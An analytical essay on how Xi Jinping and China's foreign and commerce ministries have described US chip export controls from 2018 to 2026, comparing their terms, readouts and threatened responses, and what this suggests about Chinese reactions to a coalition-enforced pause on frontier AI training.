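# How China's leaders describe US chip export controls, and what that predicts about an AI pause enforced by a coalition

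## The chip controls, the Chinese terms and the question about a pause

Since 2018, the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. The first Trump administration began these export controls, the Biden administration greatly expanded them, and the second Trump administration has tightened some and loosened others. American officials say the controls protect national security. Chinese leaders and ministries reject that explanation and say the United States is trying to stop China's rise.

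Some people who worry about advanced AI want governments to stop the training of the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, until developers can show that these systems are safe. A group of states could halt frontier training and withhold chips from China until it did the same. Nobody has tried this, so the best evidence of how China's leaders would interpret it is indirect and comes from what they said and did when Washington withheld chips for other reasons.

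Here, a coalition-enforced pause means a halt or cap on frontier AI training that some states agree on and impose on others by denying them chips. The definition excludes a treaty that China helped draft and then signed, as well as a pause that companies chose for themselves. Either might be a better idea, but the hard case is a pause that China has refused or was never asked to join.

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of calculations, split across thousands of specialised chips, so a developer with fewer or slower chips must take longer or settle for a weaker model. Chinese firms still rely on American chip designs for training. When the US tightened the controls in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the training timelines for the company's next models would probably suffer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

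Chips are also a useful thing to control for anyone who wants to enforce a pause. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Suppliers can refuse to sell advanced chips to a given buyer. Regulators can count operations to roughly measure what a system can do. Several proposals build on these properties, including a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

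Meters built into chips might let a coalition check what a country was training without cutting off its supply of chips. But Ansari says the meters still need research, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. A coalition that acted sooner would have to rely mostly on licences, blacklists and refusals to sell. Washington already uses these measures against China, which is why Beijing's view of them is relevant.

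### The controls since 2018

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls. One of its main instruments is the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and organisations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence. The entries in the table below from Huawei to the H20 chip largely follow the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The H20 dates are approximate because that report's text and table differ by about a month. The dates of the affiliates rule come from BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster, reported the May 2026 step, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide for clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), covers the November 2026 rule.

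| Date | US step |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | Bans American sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer; lifts the ban that July |
| May 2019 | Puts Huawei on the Entity List |
| May 2020 | Extends the Huawei controls to chips that foreign factories make with US technology |
| October 2022 | Controls advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole |
| October 2023 | Catches the modified chips that Nvidia had designed to fall below the 2022 limits |
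| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, more equipment and 140 more companies and organisations |
| April to August 2025 | Stops sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, then approves them for 15 percent of the proceeds |
| September to November 2025 | Extends the controls to affiliates of listed companies, then suspends the rule, now until 10 January 2027 |
| January 2026 | Opens case-by-case licensing for Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H20 |
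| 31 May 2026 | Moves to stop Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries from obtaining advanced chips |
| 16 November 2026 | Requires licences for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

Washington had targeted ZTE and Huawei individually, accusing each of particular misconduct. From 7 October 2022, a Chinese buyer of an advanced chip faced a licence requirement because of where it was, regardless of its conduct. The export-control office of Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, called the new rules unprecedented and said they were aimed at China's semiconductor, advanced computing and supercomputer industries. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, treat October 2022 as the decisive shift because the rules directly targeted the computing power behind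 frontier AI.

Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. BIS extended the controls to those chips in 2023, and Nvidia then introduced the H20.

The controls also reached further into other countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, American law can cover a chip made in Taiwan because the factory used American software or machines. The United States negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to match their equipment controls to its own, and in December 2024 it exempted countries that had aligned their policies with its own. The November 2026 rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also applies to data centres in any country that serve Chinese companies above a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict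 China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts that amount at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is small for a company that trains frontier models. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, had estimated that rented capacity abroad could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

Yet Washington has also relaxed controls in return for Chinese concessions. In July 2025 BIS dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the suspension of the affiliates rule as half of an exchange in which Beijing suspended its own restrictions on rare earths. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former US officials disliked such bargains because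 earlier administrations had refused to negotiate over national security decisions. The precedent could make it harder for a coalition to convince China that its motive is safety.

### Containment, encirclement, suppression, chokepoint

The Chinese complaints differ in how much they allege, which matters for guessing what might satisfy the person making them. English-language coverage tends to treat them as the same complaint.

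Containment (遏制, *ezhi*) is the most serious of the terms. An official who uses it accuses another state of trying to stop China's rise as a whole. Chip controls are then only one part of that effort, so granting a single export licence could not resolve the accusation. Chinese writers use the same word for American policy towards the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

The term encirclement (围堵, *weidu*) describes the other state's alleged method, which is to line up third countries around China. A Chinese official using it would have in mind deals like those with Japan and the Netherlands. It is the most awkward term for a coalition-enforced pause, because the coalition would also consist of third countries lined up to act together.

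Suppression (打压, *daya*) is narrower and much more routine. It means deliberately holding down Chinese firms or industries, and Washington could in principle remove the grievance by lifting the control in question. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, objected to the November 2026 rule by accusing the United States of suppressing the growth of China's high-tech industries, NDTV Profit reported. Xi Jinping made a more serious charge in March 2023, when he combined suppression with containment and encirclement.

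Chokepoint (卡脖子, *ka bozi*, "seizing by the neck") refers to a technology that China must import and that a foreign state can cut off. Despite the violent image, people mostly use the word in domestic discussions of what Chinese engineers need to learn to make. A speaker can call advanced memory a chokepoint without taking a view on American motives.

Ministry statements also use set terms. "Overstretching national security" means using security as a pretext for economic restrictions. "Long-arm jurisdiction" refers to US rules that bind companies in third countries, and the foreign ministry paired it with "economic coercion" in its reply to the November rule, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). Officials also say that every state has a right to development, meaning economic and technological progress, and that the controls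 violate it. This last claim would apply to an AI pause almost word for word.

English translations can obscure which Chinese term an official used. VOA reports Guo as saying that Washington was "overstretching" the concept of national security, while the commerce ministry's statement of the same day, as given in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), uses "generalized". Both probably translate the same Chinese phrase. The official English can also differ from the Chinese on purpose. Mokry (2022) cites a comparison of government work reports in which the Chinese versions portray a modest and inclusive government and the English versions a competent one, and argues that such differences are deliberate. Any argument that depends on the choice between *ezhi* and *daya* therefore has to be based on the Chinese text.

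Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at American universities, also use Beijing's terms "technological containment" and "chokepoints" as ordinary descriptions.

### Whose words count for how much

The authority of an official comment depends on its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) attributes this rule to Alice Miller, an American specialist in reading the Chinese press.

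Xi Jinping's statements therefore come first. As general secretary of the Communist Party, he has the final say in every policy area, including foreign policy. According to China Focus, his report to the party congress, which meets every five years, is the most authoritative document in the political system. His words show the line that everyone below him has to follow. They are weaker evidence of what he privately thinks, though a remark to a party audience is better evidence of that than a toast to a visiting president.

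Ministers come next, and their statements can show how the leadership wants to apply its line to a particular dispute and how much resolve it wants foreigners to see. In early 2025, Foreign Minister Wang Yi answered American economic pressure with 奉陪到底, roughly "we will keep you company to the end" (The Australia Institute, 2025).

Ministry spokespersons speak often and with their ministry's authority. Their statements are good evidence of whether the government objects to a measure, on what grounds, and whether it has threatened a countermeasure (a step China takes in declared response to a foreign restriction). They don't reliably show how strongly anyone feels. For example, the Australia Institute found that the usual formulas about American "bullying" appeared in early 2025 while Chinese commentators widely expected the new Trump administration to negotiate sooner or later.

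An editorial in *People's Daily* represents the newspaper and, through it, the party's Central Committee, so it ranks high in authority. Signed commentary ranks lower, even when the signature is a pen name such as "Zhong Sheng" (钟声), which sounds like "voice of China" and which the paper's international department appears to use. Michael Swaine, another American scholar of Chinese politics, at first called such pieces quasi-authoritative, but The China Project notes that he later demoted them to "a higher, more prominent subset of non-authoritative sources". They still show which arguments the party press wants readers to adopt. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, finds that Zhong Sheng articles on trade are meant to win over developing countries and isolate the United States diplomatically.

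Scholars speak for themselves, though some work at government institutes. They disagree with one another and give reasons for their views, which spokespersons seldom do. Their statements are useful for learning how informed people in China think about the controls, but much less so for predicting what the government will do.

*Global Times* ranks last, though foreigners quote it most readily. It is a self-financed commercial paper under *People's Daily*, and Miller held that nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense. However, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”* says the propaganda system has used *Global Times* to send deliberately vague signals. The ranking also applies to the speaker, not the outlet, so when *Global Times* prints a commerce ministry statement, as it did in November 2026, the statement has the ministry's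 authority.

That month the ministries' statements suggested a rupture was coming, while Xi barely acknowledged a dispute. On 17 November both ministries condemned the new rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Two days later Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. China's published account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The closest Xi came, in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, was to say that the two sides should constructively manage any disagreements they couldn't resolve at once.

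### Belief or tool

One explanation of the containment charge is that Chinese leaders sincerely believe the United States wants to hold their country down and take the chip controls as proof. American sources give them evidence for this. The Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress, lists slowing China's development of competitive capabilities among the aims of the controls, alongside concerns about military use. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, quotes the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, as saying after the November rule that America's best AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI. Even if this belief is partly wrong, leaders who hold it have already heard and disbelieved a security argument for withholding chips, and a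 safety argument for withholding them would sound similar.

The other explanation is that Beijing makes the charge because it is useful. Abroad, it makes each new control harder to impose and gives Beijing something to concede in negotiations. At home, it helps to mobilise companies, officials and engineers behind technological self-reliance. If so, the language should follow the negotiating calendar, and events in November 2026 fit that fairly well. A week after its threat, the commerce ministry extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, though it could have retaliated by letting the pause lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, spoke of "having some patience" and of keeping "many options", in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If Beijing makes the charge mainly because it is useful, a coalition might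 find terms on which Beijing would drop it.

However, China's restraint is only weak evidence that its leaders don't believe the US is containing it. A government that sincerely believed this about a stronger rival would still have good reason to choose carefully when to respond. The mobilising effect doesn't settle the question either. China adopted its policy of building a complete chip industry in 2014, before any of the controls in the table, so the controls gave its leaders a strong new argument for something they already wanted.

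The H20 episode shows how hard it is to tell whether Beijing distrusts American chips or is bargaining for better ones. Washington stopped sales of the H20, then allowed them again. China's internet regulator responded by raising security concerns about the chip, and in September 2025 it effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. If Beijing had simply wanted chips, it should have welcomed the H20's return, so its response looks like real distrust of a supplier whose government had just shown it could cut off sales. But the Congressional Research Service suggests that Beijing may have been using its security concerns to press for more advanced chips.

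China's leaders can believe the accusation and also use it to bargain. People who believe they have been wronged still bargain over compensation, often harder. The practical question is how much of the accusation they would still make if it gave them no bargaining advantage. What Xi tells party officials when no Americans are present is better evidence of this than what a spokesperson says during a tariff negotiation. So is language that stays the same after Washington makes a concession. The strongest evidence is the government giving up good chips or export revenue for the sake of independence, because it is then accepting a loss to act on its belief.

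## What Xi Jinping has said, 2018 to 2026

Xi Jinping seldom criticises the United States by name in public. He usually refers to "certain" countries and leaves blunter criticism to his subordinates, according to *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023). The article covers an exception, a speech of 6 March 2023 in which he accused America of leading a Western campaign against China's development. He didn't mention chips in that speech. He complained more directly about technology restrictions on other occasions, mostly in 2023 and 2024, but has since stopped.

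### The speech of 6 March 2023

Each March, China's legislature meets in Beijing alongside the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), which advises the government but cannot make laws. Xi gave the speech while visiting CPPCC members from two business bodies. The China National Democratic Construction Association is a small party of mostly businesspeople that accepts Communist rule, and the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce is the official chamber of commerce. Six members spoke before him, including Zeng Yuqun, who founded the battery maker CATL. Xi was therefore talking to a Chinese audience, but not in confidence, and the speech made the front page of *People's Daily* (Goldkorn, 2023, *Editor's note for March 7, 2023*).

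In the long English version, Xinhua's *Xi calls for guiding healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2023), Xi first praised the 2022 party congress and that year's handling of Covid, stable prices and growth of 3 percent, which he called quite high for a major economy. He then said that China's external environment had changed drastically in the five years since the previous party congress, in October 2017. In particular, he said, Western countries headed by the United States had "contained, encircled and suppressed China in an all-round way", which had brought unprecedentedly severe challenges to its development. The Chinese text also uses three verbs in a row, 遏制, 围堵 and 打压.

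He then added China's domestic troubles, repeated Covid outbreaks and a weakening economy, but said the country had still grown by 5.2 percent a year. He asked his listeners to stay calm, stay united and "have the courage to carry on our fight", and predicted that the risks would become more numerous and more serious.

The rest of the speech was about private business. Xi said the party had always regarded private entrepreneurs as its own people, and he promised them equal treatment with state-owned firms. In return, he wanted capable firms to innovate more and contribute to China's self-reliance in science and technology. He also wanted private money in major national projects and supply chains, and he reminded entrepreneurs of their duty to help others get rich.

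The accusation was useful to Xi with this audience. The party had recently put its members through lockdowns and a crackdown on technology companies, and investors were blaming his policies for the state of the economy. If hostile foreigners were responsible for much of the trouble, private firms had less reason to blame the party and more reason to help it make China self-reliant. Shirley Martey Hargis of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Wong and colleagues that Xi could "either take the blame or shift it". McDonald (2023), in *Xi accuses Biden of a 'containment' strategy that poses 'unprecedented, severe challenges'*, took the accusation as sincere and wrote that Chinese leaders really do think the United States is out to sabotage their country. We can't tell from the speech which of them was right, because a leader who believed the charge would also have had good reason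 to make it to this audience.

### The sentence missing from the English

Chinese newspapers printed the accusation in full, as Wenhui Daily (2023) did the next morning. Wong and colleagues noticed that Xinhua's first English report did not mention containment or the United States, although it kept the line about having the courage to fight.

*China Daily*'s website for English learners printed the Chinese and English texts on one page, so the cut is easy to see. The Chinese text came from CCTV's *习近平在看望参加政协会议的民建工商联界委员时强调* (2023). The English text below it quotes Xi calling the past five years "truly momentous and remarkable", then goes straight to the growth figure. It leaves out his accusation against the West, along with his references to the Covid outbreaks and economic pressure and his prediction of worse risks to come.

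That makes the omission less suspicious. An editor who was shortening a long speech and keeping the cheerful parts could have produced the same text without meaning to hide the accusation from foreigners. Xinhua's long English version, which a *China Daily* site carried on 8 March, includes the sentence. By then foreign reporters had translated it from the Chinese, and Foreign Minister Qin Gang had repeated the charge at a press conference. Mokry's argument that such differences are deliberate may hold for government work reports, which officials translate slowly and carefully, but there is little evidence for it here. Still, anyone who relied on Xinhua's English report on the first evening would have missed the most serious thing Xi said.

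### How far the speech was about chips

Xi named no technology, company or American rule. But the chip controls fall within what he described, because the five years he was discussing included the measures against ZTE and Huawei and the rules of October 2022, which were then five months old. The day before, according to the official account, *习近平在参加江苏代表团审议时强调* (2023), he had spoken of fierce international competition and told delegates from Jiangsu province that self-reliance in science and technology was the only road to high-quality development.

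But the same five years included American tariffs, sanctions over Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and new US security arrangements in Asia. "All-round" suggests he meant all of these. His request for more innovation came much later in the speech, in a list of things private firms should do, and he did not connect it to the United States. So the chip controls were probably one example of what Xi had in mind. His remarks to President Biden eight months later are much better evidence of what he thought about the controls themselves.

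### From core technologies to a red line, 2018 to 2024

Xi's early statements were about dependence. In 2016, before any of the controls, he called China's reliance on foreign core technology its greatest hidden danger. Washington banned American sales to ZTE in April 2018, and a few days later Xi told a national cybersecurity conference to speed up breakthroughs in core information technology. On 28 May, with the ban still in force, he told members of China's academies of science and engineering that a country could not get key core technologies by asking for them, buying them or begging for them. He made the chokepoint complaint without blaming Washington, and the remedy he proposed was for Chinese engineers to work harder.

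By October 2022 Xi was talking about other countries' intentions. He told the party congress that "external attempts to suppress and contain China may escalate at any time" (quoted by Wong and colleagues). He spoke nine days after Washington introduced the controls on advanced chips, but he was very unlikely to have been responding to them, because the party spends months drafting a congress report.

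Xi met Biden in Bali on 14 November 2022. According to China's official summary, which Wong and colleagues quote, he said that trying to suppress and contain China would only make its people more determined. He also objected to trade wars, technology wars and cutting supply chains, but did not single out the chip export controls that Washington had issued five weeks earlier.

Xi became more specific in San Francisco in November 2023, a month after the United States tightened those rules. According to China's readout, he told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and unilateral sanctions had seriously harmed China's legitimate interests. He then said that suppressing (打压) China's technology was containing (遏制) its high-quality development and depriving the Chinese people of their right to development. He had not made this link in March. Suppression is normally a narrower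 complaint than containment, but Xi was now treating the first as a form of the second. He asked Biden to lift the sanctions and said outside forces could not stop China's development, but he made no threats.

Xi made the threat in a phone call with Biden on 2 April 2024. He complained about a stream of measures against China's trade and technology and about the growing list of sanctioned Chinese companies. He said China's door would stay open if America wanted cooperation, but that China would not sit back and watch if America insisted on suppressing its high-tech development and depriving it of its legitimate right to development. The official English translates *daya* ("suppressing") as "containing", which makes the charge broader than the original. Xi didn't say what China would do, but this is the only readout compared here in which he made a Chinese response conditional on American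 technology policy.

Xi gave his fullest statement of principle at his last meeting with Biden, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Han and Yang, in *习近平同美国总统拜登在利马举行会晤*, reported it for Xinhua as a list of lessons from the previous four years. Xi said that containing China was unwise and would not succeed. He also said that neither country should hold the other down from a "position of strength", or take away the other's legitimate right to development to keep its own lead. He named four red lines that the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political path and system, and China's right to development.

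In Lima, Xi came close to naming the chip controls. He said that "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's own description of its policy of tightly guarding a few sensitive technologies, was no way for a major country to behave. He accepted that every state has security needs, but said that states should not overstretch the concept of national security, let alone use it as an excuse for malicious restrictions on others. Trump had just won the election and Biden had two months left in office, so Xi was probably addressing the next administration too.

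In Lima, Xi objected to a particular motive, one country's wish to stay ahead. A coalition enforcing a pause would fit his description exactly if it denied chips to China while its own companies kept training. If those companies stopped training too, he would find it harder to make the same accusation. However, the coalition's members would presumably keep the models they already had, and if those were better than China's, he could say that the pause had locked in their lead.

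### The milder readouts of 2025 and 2026

Xi next met an American president on 30 October 2025, when he saw Trump in Busan, South Korea. The account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), contains almost none of this language. In it, Xi called friction between the world's two largest economies normal and told Trump that China had no intention to challenge or supplant anyone. The account does not mention technology controls or the right to development. Xi mentioned retaliation only to say that the two countries should not fall into a "vicious cycle" of it.

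When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed on what Xi called a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described this in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) as a relationship in which competition stays within proper limits and differences are manageable. Xi still warned that mishandling Taiwan would lead to "clashes and even conflicts". In Lima he had named both Taiwan and the right to development as red lines, but in Beijing he defended only Taiwan.

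Xi came a little closer to the subject in Washington on 24 September 2026, when he said the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). One could read this as a mild objection to the chip controls, though he addressed it to both governments. At the welcome ceremony he said competition should be a race to catch up with one another, not a wrestling match, as Hindustan Times reported in *Xi Jinping says US, China have 'responsibility to ensure AI development*. He also said Chinese firms hoped for fair treatment in America, according to DNA's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. In San Francisco he had asked Washington to lift its sanctions.

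Xi then met Trump in Shenzhen, three days after Washington issued the November rule and two days after both ministries condemned it. Xinhua's Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), does not mention chips or export controls. On trade, Xi asked for more communication and for each side to address the other's concerns. As before, he warned Washington only about Taiwan, telling it to do the right thing and avoid "major disruptions", in Global Times's (2026) translation.

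Some reporters thought Xi was alluding to the chip rule. A syndicated report that NDTV carried called his remark about constructively managing disagreements a veiled reference to the new American measures. It may have been, but the same sentence contains his advice to lengthen the list of cooperation and shorten the list of problems, which he had already given in Busan and in Washington, so at least part of it was stock language. If he was objecting, he used words that didn't commit him to anything.

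The table compares these statements. The second column records whether Xi blamed the United States by name, rather than just mentioning it, because he can't avoid mentioning it when he is talking to its president.

| Occasion | Names the US as at fault? | Names technology controls? | Warns of a response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches on core technology, April and May 2018 | No | No, only China's dependence on foreign technology | No |
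| Party congress, October 2022 | No, only "external" attempts | No | No |
| Bali, November 2022 | By implication | Only in general, as a technology war | No, but says pressure will backfire |
| Business advisers, March 2023 | Yes | No | No, but calls for the courage to fight |
| San Francisco, November 2023 | Yes | Yes, export controls, investment screening and sanctions | No |
| Phone call, April 2024 | Yes | Yes, technology measures and sanctions lists | Yes, China will not "sit back" |
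| Lima, November 2024 | Yes | Nearly, as "small yard, high fence" | Implied, by calling development a red line |
| Busan, October 2025 | No | No | No, advises both sides against retaliation |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No | No | Only over Taiwan |
| Washington, September 2026 | No | No, asks both sides not to guard against each other in AI | Not over technology |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No | No | Only over Taiwan |

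### Changed belief or truce diplomacy

One possible explanation for the milder tone is that Xi no longer thinks the United States is trying to hold China down. He had some reason to change his mind, since Washington had suspended the affiliates rule and begun to consider licences for the H200, and Trump talks about China very differently from Biden.

Later events weaken this explanation. Washington tightened the controls again in May and November 2026, and Xi's tone did not harden. If American concessions had persuaded him that containment was over, the new restrictions should have made him doubt it, but the Shenzhen readout shows no sign of doubt. His tone seems to have followed the state of the negotiations rather than the controls.

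Xi's tone had shifted in a similar way before. In March 2023, he told members of the CPPCC that the external environment for China's development had changed drastically for the worse. On 29 December, six weeks after the San Francisco summit, he told the body's New Year gathering that this environment had continued to improve, according to the text of his *在全国政协新年茶话会上的讲话* (2023). Just over three months later, he warned Biden that China would not sit back and watch. Washington had kept the controls in place throughout, so the obvious explanation for the positive assessment in December is that the summit had gone well.

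The New Year speech also gives some reason to doubt that Xi's remarks to Chinese audiences reveal what he believes. When the party's line is that relations are improving, he will say so at home too.

Truce diplomacy explains the Shenzhen episode better. The United States and China had agreed in Busan to suspend their newest export restrictions for a year, and in September 2026 they extended their trade truce until 10 January 2027. Xi wanted to keep the truce. "Trump is Xi's best option," said Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, in the syndicated report that NDTV carried. According to that report, officials in Beijing had realised that divisions within the administration were driving the latest controls, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the president. Attacking the new rule at the summit would have put Trump on the defensive over controls that Beijing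 hoped he might restrain. The ministries had already objected, so Xi lost little by staying silent. State media carried a complaint the same day, when He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that Washington should take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced.

Xi had made his complaints to Biden in person in San Francisco and Lima, so the presence of an American president can't be the whole reason for his restraint with Trump. One difference is that China had since discovered how much it could hurt the United States by withholding rare earths. Beijing had forced Washington back to negotiations at least three times since April 2025, according to the Financial Times' *Η Κίνα είναι πλέον ισότιμος ανταγωνιστής των ΗΠΑ*, a report published in Greek translation. In *米中首脳会談と「建設的戦略安定関係」* (2026), Yamaguchi, a researcher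 at Japan's defence ministry institute, also finds that Beijing had become more confident in dealing with Washington since Busan. So Xi may have changed his mind about American power. He could still think that the United States wants to contain China but is less able to.

Chinese specialists do not think the US has given up competing with China. ShanghaiTech University's strategy note *中美元首会晤后 大国博弈进入"建设性战略稳定"新阶段* (2026) describes the truce as a fragile, tactical easing that left the deeper conflict unresolved. In the same syndicated report on NDTV, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said after the Shenzhen summit that the meeting would not change America's basic choice to compete with China, and that "we need not harbor excessive illusions".

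People closer to the government also still make the old complaint. Li Yan directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. Li's *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, a warm commentary on the Washington summit, says that responsible countries must not use core technology as a bargaining chip or overstretch national security to cut AI supply chains. This is nearly what Xi told Biden in Lima, except that Li does not say which country is doing it.

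None of this is direct evidence of what Xi thinks. The best evidence would be what he has told senior party officials in private since Busan. Wong and colleagues note that his harsher remarks about America have often reached the public only later, when subordinates passed them on, so he may be speaking much more harshly in private. Truce diplomacy is still the better explanation for his public restraint, mainly because his tone changed with the truce but not when the controls changed. A coalition planning a pause should therefore not take his recent silence on chips as a sign that he now accepts the controls, and he has not publicly withdrawn the red line he drew in Lima.

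The coming months may provide a better test. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, told CNA that he expects more tit-for-tat once the new US Congress meets in January, when the truce also expires. If the truce collapses and Xi talks about containment again, his mildness was probably diplomatic, but if he stays mild, the case that he has changed his mind will be much stronger than it is now.

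## Foreign and commerce ministry statements on each control

Xi stopped complaining about chips in his public meetings with Trump, but his ministries kept objecting to new American controls, often within a day. The foreign ministry's spokespersons answer reporters' questions at regular briefings, while the commerce ministry holds briefings and issues written statements.

The table compares eleven replies from the foreign and commerce ministries, starting with those to the controls of October 2022. It is a selection, so the counts below apply only to these replies. It leaves out Foreign Minister Qin Gang's press conference of 7 March 2023 because he was repeating Xi's general charge from the day before, not answering a new control.

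| Date and speaker | Step | Charge | Principle | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2022, foreign ministry | US controls on advanced chips and equipment | Hegemony, suppression of Chinese firms | Fair competition, trade rules, supply chains | None, but says the controls will backfire |
| 12 December 2022, commerce ministry | The same controls | Overstretching national security | World Trade Organization rules, supply chains | Files a legal complaint |
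| 2 April 2023, foreign minister | Japan's planned limits on equipment exports | Bullying, suppression, blockade | Do not do to others what was done to you | None, but says a blockade will make China more self-reliant |
| 2 December 2024, commerce ministry | US controls on memory, equipment and more companies | Economic coercion, bullying, long-arm jurisdiction | Market rules, supply chains | Firm actions |
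| 3 December 2024, foreign ministry | The same controls | Malicious suppression, long-arm jurisdiction | Fair competition, supply chains | Necessary measures |
| 14 January 2025, foreign ministry | US limits on AI exports worldwide | Malicious suppression, hegemony | Right to development, market rules, supply chains | Resolute actions |
| 25 April 2026, commerce ministry | MATCH Act, a US bill to align allies' equipment controls | Overstretching national security | Trade order, supply chains | Necessary measures |
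| 4 June 2026, commerce ministry | US move to close chip "loopholes" | Abuse of export controls, discrimination | Trade order, supply chains | None |
| 17 November 2026, commerce ministry | US rule on remote access to chips | Overstretching national security, interference in trade | Leaders' consensus, market rules, supply chains | Countermeasures if the US persists |
| 17 November 2026, foreign ministry | The same rule | Suppression, economic coercion, long-arm jurisdiction | Leaders' consensus, supply chains | Necessary measures |
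| 4 December 2026, foreign ministry | US controls in general | "Technological iron curtain" | Says such measures are unpopular | None |

### The standard reply and how it has changed

Nine of the eleven replies say that the controls disrupt global supply chains, and nearly all accuse Washington of abusing export controls. On 4 June 2026, a reporter asked He Yongqian, a commerce ministry spokesperson, about the American move to close chip "loopholes". Her answer made little more than these two points and would have fit any control since 2022. According to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026), she said that Washington had repeatedly abused export controls in the name of national security, and she urged it to correct its practices.

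In this mostly commercial argument, China is one of many trading countries that lose when a government interferes in the chip market. Xi's complaint about the right to development appears in only one of the eleven replies. Guo Jiakun made it in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers with different access to AI chips. In Xinhua's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against U.S. AI restrictions*, Guo called AI "a shared asset of all humanity" and accused the United States of creating hierarchies in AI and depriving developing countries, including China, of their right to technological progress.

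The ministry's reply to the January 2025 rule is probably a better guide to how it would answer a pause than its replies that invoked market rules. It is natural to invoke market rules when Washington stops a company from buying a product. But the January 2025 rule limited how much AI computing power whole countries could have, and a coalition-enforced pause would do the same to countries outside the coalition.

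The ministries seldom discuss the danger Washington cites to justify its controls. A US House committee said the MATCH Act would keep advanced semiconductors from the Chinese military. The commerce ministry's reply, in Global Times' *China to closely follow progress of relevant legislation, carefully assess its impact*, did not mention the military. Officials may be evading the security argument, or they may think it is a pretext and see little reason to debate its details.

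The commerce ministry came closer to answering in October 2026, after Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. It said China gives equal weight to development and security, and Chinese companies offer safe and reliable services, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In this case the Americans were calling Chinese products unsafe, so the ministry had its own companies' reputation to defend.

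Accusations about American motives have become less sweeping. In October 2022, Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said that Washington wanted to maintain its "sci-tech hegemony" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022*). Guo also spoke of hegemony in January 2025. None of the five replies from 2026 mentions it.

In November 2026 both ministries made a newer complaint, that Washington was breaking an agreement. The commerce ministry said the remote-access rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two heads of state, according to Global Times. The ministries had less of an agreement to cite before the truce, but Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US semiconductor export control measures* (2024) quotes the commerce ministry accusing the United States of "saying one thing and doing another" in December 2024. Washington can answer this complaint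 by withdrawing a rule, but each promise that Beijing believes Washington has broken gives China a reason to doubt the next one, including a promise to restore chip sales once a pause ends.

The ministries' warnings vary more than their accusations. In October 2022 Mao made no threat and predicted only that the controls would hurt and isolate the United States. In December 2024 both ministries promised to protect China's interests, according to China Daily. He Yongqian made no threat in June 2026, within weeks of Trump's visit to Beijing. The commerce ministry's 17 November statement was the most explicit because it used the word "countermeasures", but it also asked Washington to return to consultation.

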